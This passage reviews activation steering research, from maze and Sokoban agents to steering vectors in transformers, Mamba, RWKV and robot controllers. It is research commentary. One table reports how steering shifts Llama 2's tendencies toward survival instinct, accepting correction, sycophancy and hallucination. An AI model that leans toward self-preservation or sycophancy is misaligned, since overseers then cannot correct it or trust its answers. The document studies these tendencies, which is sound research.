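Mini and colleagues describe the vectors as changing the agent's goals. If the cheese vector controlled how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should strengthen the pursuit and subtracting it should weaken it, as attribute vectors for melodies could raise or lower the density of notes. The agent's preference for cheese had room to increase, since it misses the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes. The pull of the corner was also strong enough to reduce, because the agent often went there without any edit.

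A vector that represents an object or a path would explain the asymmetry better. Suppose cheese at a certain place produces a signal of 1, its absence produces 0, and later layers register only whether the signal exceeds 0.5. Subtracting the cheese vector lowers the signal from 1 to 0, so later layers no longer register the cheese. Adding it raises the signal to 2, which still registers as one piece of cheese. In a maze without a path to the extreme corner, the corner signal starts at 0. Adding the corner vector raises it to 1, so later layers register a path, while subtracting the vector lowers it to −1, which still registers as no path.

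Other results fit this account. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, which would be expected if the vector signals cheese at a particular place rather than a general desire for cheese. If the account is right, adding the vector to a maze without cheese should also attract the agent. Mini and colleagues came close to testing this when they edited channel 55 in mazes without cheese, and the edits did attract the agent.

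The evidence on the corner vector is less clear. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the top right and that the vector raises it. The vector often worked in other mazes, but this does not distinguish a priority from a signal for a path, because the corner is in much the same place in every maze. Subtracting the vector failed, which counts against a simple priority. But the network might represent that priority in several places, so that lowering it in one layer has little effect.

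### Adding a route to a Sokoban agent's plan

The maze agent has no memory, so an edit must be applied at every step to keep affecting it. A recurrent agent can carry a plan from one move to the next. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several groups studied Sokoban agents with a design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each of the agent's three layers is an LSTM whose gates use small convolutional filters. The layer's states are grids with 32 channels and one position for every square of the board. The agent runs the three layers three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game's rules.

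Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation of the network's plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The agent sometimes walks in cycles at the start, which gives the network more time to compute before it has to push a box.

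Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the memory cells of their own DRC agent. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe has five possible outputs, the four directions and "never". Its only inputs are the 32 activations at that square, so it has 160 weights. Adding the activations at surrounding squares improved the predictions very little, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's position.

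Each answer has its own weight vector. To change the plan at a square, Bush and colleagues added the vector for the desired answer to the memory cells there.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent always took the short route. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had passed that point. The edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of about the same length. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations.

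| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors beat the random ones in every layer, but the random vectors worked far more often than one might expect, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, a mean of 27.8 and a standard deviation of 37.9 imply that at least one of the five random sets succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Almost any disturbance on the short route may keep the agent off it, and these levels offer only one other route. The best evidence that the vector's content matters therefore comes from the edits to the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never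 worked.

Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's own path largely by avoiding squares it represents as "never". Vectors that were too short had little effect, and vectors that were too long lowered the success rate, probably because they moved the network's state outside its normal range. Editing more squares of the long route raised the success rate when the vectors were short and lowered it when they were long.

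### Solving levels that the agent normally fails

Making an agent take a detour interferes with its play, so damage could still explain some of these successes. Bush and colleagues therefore also tried to improve the agent's play. They designed 200 levels with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent made this mistake every time. When Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for a few steps first, it solved most of the levels, presumably because the extra computation let it extend its plan back from the end of the corridor to the entrance.

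Adding probe vectors could replace this extra time. Bush and colleagues added either a vector for the direction in which the agent should step into the corridor or one for the direction in which it should push the first box out of the way. With either edit, the agent could solve some levels it otherwise failed, but the results depended on the layer. In layer 2, the step vector worked well, while the push vector did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the push vector worked much better than the step vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two kinds of plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

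This is harder to explain as damage, because the agent had to complete the rest of the puzzle correctly. But the experimenters supplied the most important part of the answer, as Giulianelli and colleagues did when they gave an LSTM the correct grammatical number.

### Channels that hold the route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that one can read much of the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden states in a DRC agent and labelled 59 of them "path channels". A high activation at a square in a channel for "right", for example, means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Some of these channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later ones. This lets the network store two moves for the same square, such as when one box has to cross it to the right and another has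 to cross it downwards later.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory by setting a channel's previous value to zero at each step and letting the network recompute its activation from the current picture and the other channels. The channel can still respond to the current board, so this disturbs the network less than holding the channel at zero. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share solved by 41.3 per cent.

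They then edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different next action, and compared the results with those of edits based on probes.

| What they edited | Success in changing the action |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
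| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The first two rows give little evidence about planning, because these channels hold a decision the network has already made. The channels for agent movement did worse than those for boxes because they only matter when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included cases where it was pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues overstate the difference between probes and channels when they conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour but does not cause it. They argue that probes also give weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan. For boxes, however, the probe succeeded almost as often as the channels, and the reported margins of error (2.5 points for the probe and 2.1 for the channels) overlap. The criticism is much stronger for the agent's own movement. Classifiers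 trained on image concepts had a similar fault, since the weights that best detect a property can point away from the direction that changes it. Bush and colleagues' high success rates for the agent's path don't directly contradict the criticism, since they edited a different agent and also used "never" vectors to discourage the alternative route.

### How one edited square can change a whole route

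Because the plan is stored in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace its construction in the weights. The first layers mark short pieces of a route beside the boxes and the targets. Filters between the path channels then extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The filters that continue a route straight have larger weights than those that turn it, so a route turns mainly where it cannot go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same filters carry back along the route, erasing it and allowing another to form.

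When two routes start from the same box, the channels for their directions suppress each other at that square until only the stronger stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other going right and then down. After they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This mechanism could explain why Bush and colleagues needed to add a direction at only one square of the long route. The filters would extend that piece of the route towards the target, and the "never" vectors would erase the competing route, much as a wall does. The two groups studied different agents, trained separately, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of filter in four further networks, so the mechanism does not seem specific to one training run.

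It also explains the agent's preference for short routes. A short route usually wins because its pieces meet sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Longer routes do not have weaker activations, even though training penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited the difference in timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Finally, they used the mechanism to help the agent solve larger levels. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans faded over longer distances. Multiplying the weights of the extension filters by 1.4 stabilised longer routes, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. Like the CoinRun edits, this changed weights instead of activations, but it strengthened an ability the network already had.

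## How these methods relate to steering in transformer language models

Adding vectors to activations was already a common way to steer transformer language models by the time researchers edited the plans of Sokoban agents. Most of the operations involved were older. But two groups can arrive at the same operation independently, so a similarity between their methods doesn't by itself show that one influenced the other.

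### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens and computes a vector for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

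Each block contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer $L$, the model converts $h_L$ into a probability for every possible next token.

Writing out all the additions after layer $\ell$ gives

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \text{block}_k(h_{k-1})$$

A vector $v$ added to $h_\ell$ therefore remains a term of the final sum. No forget gate shrinks it, but later blocks compute their updates from the edited stream and may strengthen or cancel $v$. An edit to an LSTM's memory cell carries over to the next word automatically, whereas an edit at one position of a transformer reaches later positions only if attention heads carry it there. The experimenter therefore has to choose the positions as well as the layer.

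### Following a classifier

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a trained transformer with a small classifier for the desired attribute. The classifier was either a list of words chosen by the user or a single trained layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. Gradients from the classifier pushed the model's activations towards the attribute throughout the writing of a text. Giulianelli and colleagues had used the same operation a year earlier, but only once per sentence, to correct the number of a verb in an LSTM.

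Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, replaced the repeated gradients with fixed vectors. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For every attention head of the language model LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent on held-out examples. They then edited only the heads with the most accurate probes:

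$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\left(\text{Att}_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream, $\text{Att}_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $Q_l^h$ is the matrix that maps this output back into the stream. The direction $\theta_l^h$ points towards truthful answers, $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Since $Q_l^h$ is linear, the edit adds the constant vector $\alpha \sum_h \sigma_l^h Q_l^h \theta_l^h$ to the stream, which is a steering vector restricted to the subspace that the chosen heads can write to.

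Li and colleagues considered two candidates for $\theta$: the probe's weights and the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Pahde and colleagues had compared the same two kinds of vector in image classifiers. Moving along the probe's weights is equivalent to one gradient step, as in the LSTM experiment. But the LSTM correction depended on the classifier's error, whereas Li and colleagues added the same amount regardless of how truthful the answer already looked.

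The fixed target also removes the main practical objection to the LSTM experiment, which was that it needed the correct label for each sentence. Li and colleagues always push towards "truthful", so they do not need to know the answer to the question. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, truthfulness rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. A model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", so they also scored how informative the answers were. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

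### From single sentences to behaviours

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, brought the recovery of sentences from LSTMs to GPT-2, a transformer with 12 layers. As in the LSTM experiment, they froze the weights and optimised one added vector for each target sentence. They measured recovery in BLEU:

| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
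|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 34.0 | |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feedforward network | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Just before the output layer | 6.7 | |

Adding a constant vector just before the output layer favours the same words at every position, so it is a poor way to produce a sentence. In the middle layers, a single edit at the first token was nearly enough to produce one, probably because later tokens can attend to that position throughout the sentence. An LSTM would instead have to carry the information forward in its cell state.

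GPT-2 was also easier to work with than the LSTMs. The method recovered sequences of up to 128 tokens, and the Adam optimiser, which had failed on the LSTMs, found the vectors. For most sentences, searches from eight starting points all succeeded and found vectors that were close together. The mean of the eight vectors recovered the sentence with a BLEU of 99.4.

The LSTM study had not established whether the vectors of related sentences have anything in common. Subramani and colleagues tested this by averaging the vectors of 100 sentences for each of two sentiments and subtracting one mean from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a constant and added it to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" The output was unchanged at a multiplier of 1, became repetitive text about a bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant." at 2. MusicVAE's attribute vectors use the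 same arithmetic, but on codes from an encoder.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dispensed with the optimisation. In their method, activation addition, the model reads two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter records the residual stream at one layer for both, subtracts, and adds a multiple $c$ of the difference while the model reads another prompt:

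$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Mini and colleagues calculated their cheese vector in the same way. Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL. When they added it at the best layer, over 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Reducing offensive language was harder. In the model OPT, steering lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

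Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, object that a vector from a single pair works inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues.) They averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question $p$, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, $c_p$, and once by the letter of the opposite answer, $c_n$:

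$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right]$$

Here $a_L$ is the residual stream at layer $L$, at the position of the answer letter. Both sides of the subtraction contain the same question, so most of its content cancels, just as the content of the photographs cancelled when White subtracted sharp images from blurred copies. The letters cancel only if the answer showing the behaviour is A about as often as B.

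Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. The table shows the mean probability that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour, on 50 new questions each:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
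| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Each maze vector worked only when added or only when subtracted, but for six of the seven behaviours tested in the paper, the vector worked in both directions. The exception is sycophancy, where adding the vector slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers. This contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently steers all the tested behaviours on multiple-choice questions.

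The next table matches each method with its closest earlier counterparts.

| Transformer method | Source of the vector | Place of the edit | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | Gradient of a classifier, recomputed during generation | Hidden activations | Giulianelli and colleagues' correction of an LSTM (2018) |
| Subramani and colleagues | Optimisation for one sentence | A middle layer, at the first or every token | Recovery of sentences from LSTMs (2019) |
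| Li and colleagues | Probe weights or difference of means | Selected attention heads, while the model answers | Removal of cues from image classifiers (2019) |
| Turner and colleagues | Difference between two prompts | Residual stream, at some positions | Sketch-RNN's pig and cat (2017); the cheese vector (2023) |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Mean difference over many pairs | Residual stream, after the prompt | Deep Feature Interpolation (2016); MusicVAE (2018) |

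These methods do not exactly match steering in transformers. Deep Feature Interpolation never ran the layers above its edit, and MusicVAE's decoder had been trained to generate music from the kind of code that the experimenters edited. The cheese vector is the closest match, because Mini and colleagues took it from a hidden layer, added it to the same layer and ran the rest of the network.

### Precedence and influence

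The LSTM study and the GPT-2 study are the only pair here for which it is fully documented that the later method developed from the earlier one. Nishant Subramani is the first author of both, the GPT-2 study cites the LSTM study, and both optimise the same quantity.

The maze experiments and activation addition are related projects that both appeared in 2023 and share an author, Ulisse Mini. In the activation addition paper, Turner and colleagues cite the maze study, which edited a convolutional network, as past work that led them to expect edits to the middle layers to be the most effective. In the maze study, Mini and colleagues took the term "steering vectors" from the 2022 paper on GPT-2, a transformer.

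Turner and colleagues also acknowledge older precedents: the smile vectors of White and of Larsen and colleagues, both from 2016, and Mikolov's arithmetic on word vectors. These citations show that they saw the resemblance, but not that they got the idea from this earlier work. The citations come from an October 2024 revision, so they may be later additions.

The steering papers give a less complete history of classifier-based editing. Li and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both trace the editing of activations to *Plug and Play Language Models*, and neither paper's related-work section mentions the LSTM correction published a year earlier. Turner and colleagues describe inference-time intervention as an independent development. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote both *Inference-Time Intervention* and the 2017 paper on concept activation vectors, which was part of the image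 work. They may have carried the idea of a classifier's direction from the earlier paper to the later one, but the later paper's related-work section does not mention the earlier one.

Panickssery and colleagues discuss only studies of language models in their related work. Deep Feature Interpolation and MusicVAE came first, but nothing in that section suggests that they directly influenced contrastive activation addition. Earlier work may still have influenced it indirectly, because Panickssery and colleagues built on Turner and colleagues, who knew White's work. The missing citations therefore don't prove that Panickssery and colleagues reinvented the method.

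### What the transformer work added

Researchers had already used vector addition and edited networks trained for another purpose before the transformer studies. Those studies greatly widened the range of properties that one network could be steered towards. MusicVAE's vectors changed five measurable features of melodies, and the maze vectors concerned cheese and a corner of the maze. With general language models, researchers steered towards topics, sentiments, refusal and truthfulness, and judged the results in the models' open-ended text.

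The vectors also became much easier to make. Roberts and colleagues measured 370,000 melodies to obtain theirs, and Shen and colleagues scored 500,000 generated faces. Activation addition needs only two prompts, because a language model already responds to a written description of the property. Some earlier vectors also came from a single pair of inputs, but the experimenter had to draw a pig or alter a maze to create the pair.

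Open-ended behaviour is harder to score than whether a verb is singular or plural, so Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly each free-form answer showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. They also had to limit the steering multiplier because large values made the text worse, just as large steps had spoiled generated faces.

### Back to recurrent networks with Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of similar size. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous hidden state, so training has to compute the steps in order. The newer models restrict the recurrence to avoid this. In simplified form, a layer updates its state $s_t$ by

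$$s_t = a_t \odot s_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ do not depend on $s_{t-1}$. Two steps then combine into one step of the same form:

$$s_t = (a_t \odot a_{t-1}) \odot s_{t-2} + (a_t \odot b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

A computer can therefore combine many steps in parallel. In Mamba, the layer's current input determines how much of the state to keep and what to add, much like the gates of an LSTM. Each layer also has a small convolution over recent tokens. RWKV alternates "time mix" modules, which carry the state, with "channel mix" modules, which act like a transformer's feedforward network. Both models have a residual stream from layer to layer, so an experimenter can edit either the stream or the state.

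Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried both, using the questions of Panickssery and colleagues. (The version published at the AAAI conference is *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025).) For a behaviour $z$, they computed two vectors at each layer from the values at the answer letter:

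$$v_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \neg z], \quad v_{\text{state}} = \mathbb{E}[s \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \neg z]$$

They expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information about earlier text has to pass through a compressed state. The results did not support this. Adding $v_{\text{act}}$ changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV also showed smaller effects than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but its responses were steadier as the multiplier changed.

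The gap between 0.15 for survival instinct and 0.2 for hallucination is too small to support a conclusion about the two architectures. Paulo and colleagues also reported the best layer for each multiplier, which exaggerates the effect in every model, especially in models with more layers.

Steering through the state worked too. In the simplified equation, a vector added to the state at one token remains $k$ tokens later, multiplied by the intervening values of $a$, so Paulo and colleagues could add a state vector just once, right before RWKV's answer. A vector from the prompts "Use French." and "Write in English." made the model tell a story in French about a dog. They give such stories as examples but don't report a success rate.

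Using both vectors together had only a slightly larger effect than using one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the activations already changes the state, so editing the state as well adds little. The upper limit on probabilities does not fully explain the small gain for effects of this size. If each edit alone raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.65, and their effects add up in log-odds, both together should raise it to 0.78, close to the simple sum of 0.80. The rest of the shortfall must come from how the network responds to the two changes.

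Billa's results bear on which layer to edit. Billa applied a model's output layer directly to intermediate activations and checked whether it already gave the right next word. Across 24 two-way concepts in five transformers, this predicted how well a difference of means could steer the model, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Probe accuracy did not predict this well. In one transformer, a trained classifier was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. In Mamba and RWKV, too, the output layer gave the right word only when applied to activations from late in the network. This suggests editing late layers to steer these models towards particular words, but Billa did not steer either model. Paulo and colleagues found the middle layers best for steering behaviours.

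### Amplifying units in Mamba

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve Mamba's general performance instead of moving it towards a chosen behaviour. The aim resembles that of Bau and colleagues when they silenced faulty channels in an image generator, but the edit strengthens activations. In a version of Mamba with 130 million parameters, a measure of how widely information is spread over the parameters peaked at layer 20. They interpreted this as a bottleneck and proceeded in three steps:

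1. Select the "subspaces" at layer 20 whose activations vary most with the input. This gave 668 out of 768.
2. Set each to zero in turn and measure the loss of accuracy in predicting the next token.
3. Multiply the 435 whose removal cost at least 2 per cent by 5, and the 155 whose removal made little difference by 2.

Mamba's vectors have 768 entries at this model size, so each "subspace" appears to be a single unit. If so, the edit amplifies 590 of the 768 units, or 77 per cent of the layer, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck.

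Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual tasks. In the small Mamba, accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent at finding a fact hidden in a long text, and from 66.7 to 76 per cent at answering questions about such texts. Larger versions gained less: on the same group of long-text tests, the average rose by 5.8 points for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest.

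Some of the other figures conflict. The average improvement reported for the small Mamba, 23.32 per cent, is higher than the largest, 17.5 per cent, which was on a test of following instructions. A separate table lists accuracy on that test as 72.5 per cent both with and without the edit. In the same table, amplifying random units lowered accuracy to 67.0 per cent, so the choice of units matters, but there the chosen units only avoided a drop in accuracy.

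They also redesigned Mamba to remove the bottleneck and retrained it from scratch, which improved its results on long texts. They made seven changes at once and did not test them separately, so it is unclear whether removing the bottleneck caused the improvement.

### Conceptors in language models and robots

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) credit Jaeger's 2014 work on conceptors and use its formula and logical operations. According to them, Postmus and Abreu first applied conceptors to language models in 2024. They also report that a 2025 study by the same pair found that conceptors were more effective than added vectors and that combining conceptors through logical operations worked better than combining vectors.

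Miao and colleagues applied the method to networks that control robots. Most of these take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The researchers recorded activations at one layer during successful and failed attempts at a task, computed a conceptor for each and combined them:

$$C_{\text{steer}} = C_{\text{success}} \wedge \neg C_{\text{failure}}$$

They then replaced each activation vector $h$ at that layer with

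$$h' = \left[(1-\beta)I + \beta C_{\text{steer}}\right]h$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full filter). The effect is easy to calculate for directions that the two conceptors share. The last column uses $\beta = 0.5$.

| Direction is active in | Success factor | Failure factor | Factor in $C_{\text{steer}}$ | Final factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
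| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Failures only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The filter weakens what is specific to failures, but it weakens what successes and failures have in common almost as much.

Jaeger's reservoir passes its state through the filter at every time step, so the damping accumulates, whereas each activation vector in the robot networks passes through the filter only once on its way up through the network. Unlike Jaeger, Miao and colleagues subtract the mean activation before computing each conceptor. Their conceptors therefore contain no information about the difference between the two means, which is the only information that contrastive activation addition uses.

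For each task, Miao and colleagues fitted the filter on 15 attempts and tested it on 30 new ones. On ten long kitchen and tabletop tasks in simulation, it raised the average success rate of the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ from 43 to 76 per cent, or to 80 per cent with a separate filter for each step of computing a movement. Contrastive activation addition raised it by only 4 points. The starting rate was low partly because they deliberately used an early training checkpoint that still failed often. On seven tasks in varied simulated kitchens, the filter raised the success rate from 40 to 55 per cent. On three tasks with real robots, they report an average gain of about 40 points.

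The evidence for subtracting failures is mixed. A filter built from successes alone reached only 63 per cent on the ten long tasks, but it did slightly better than the combined filter in the varied kitchens, at 56 per cent. The main comparison also has no random filter of the same strength, which would show how much of the gain comes from damping activations alone.

Miao and colleagues also report that a filter fitted on one task can help with another, but some of the printed figures cannot be right. They report that one transferred filter added 67 points on a task where the unedited model already succeeded 80 per cent of the time.
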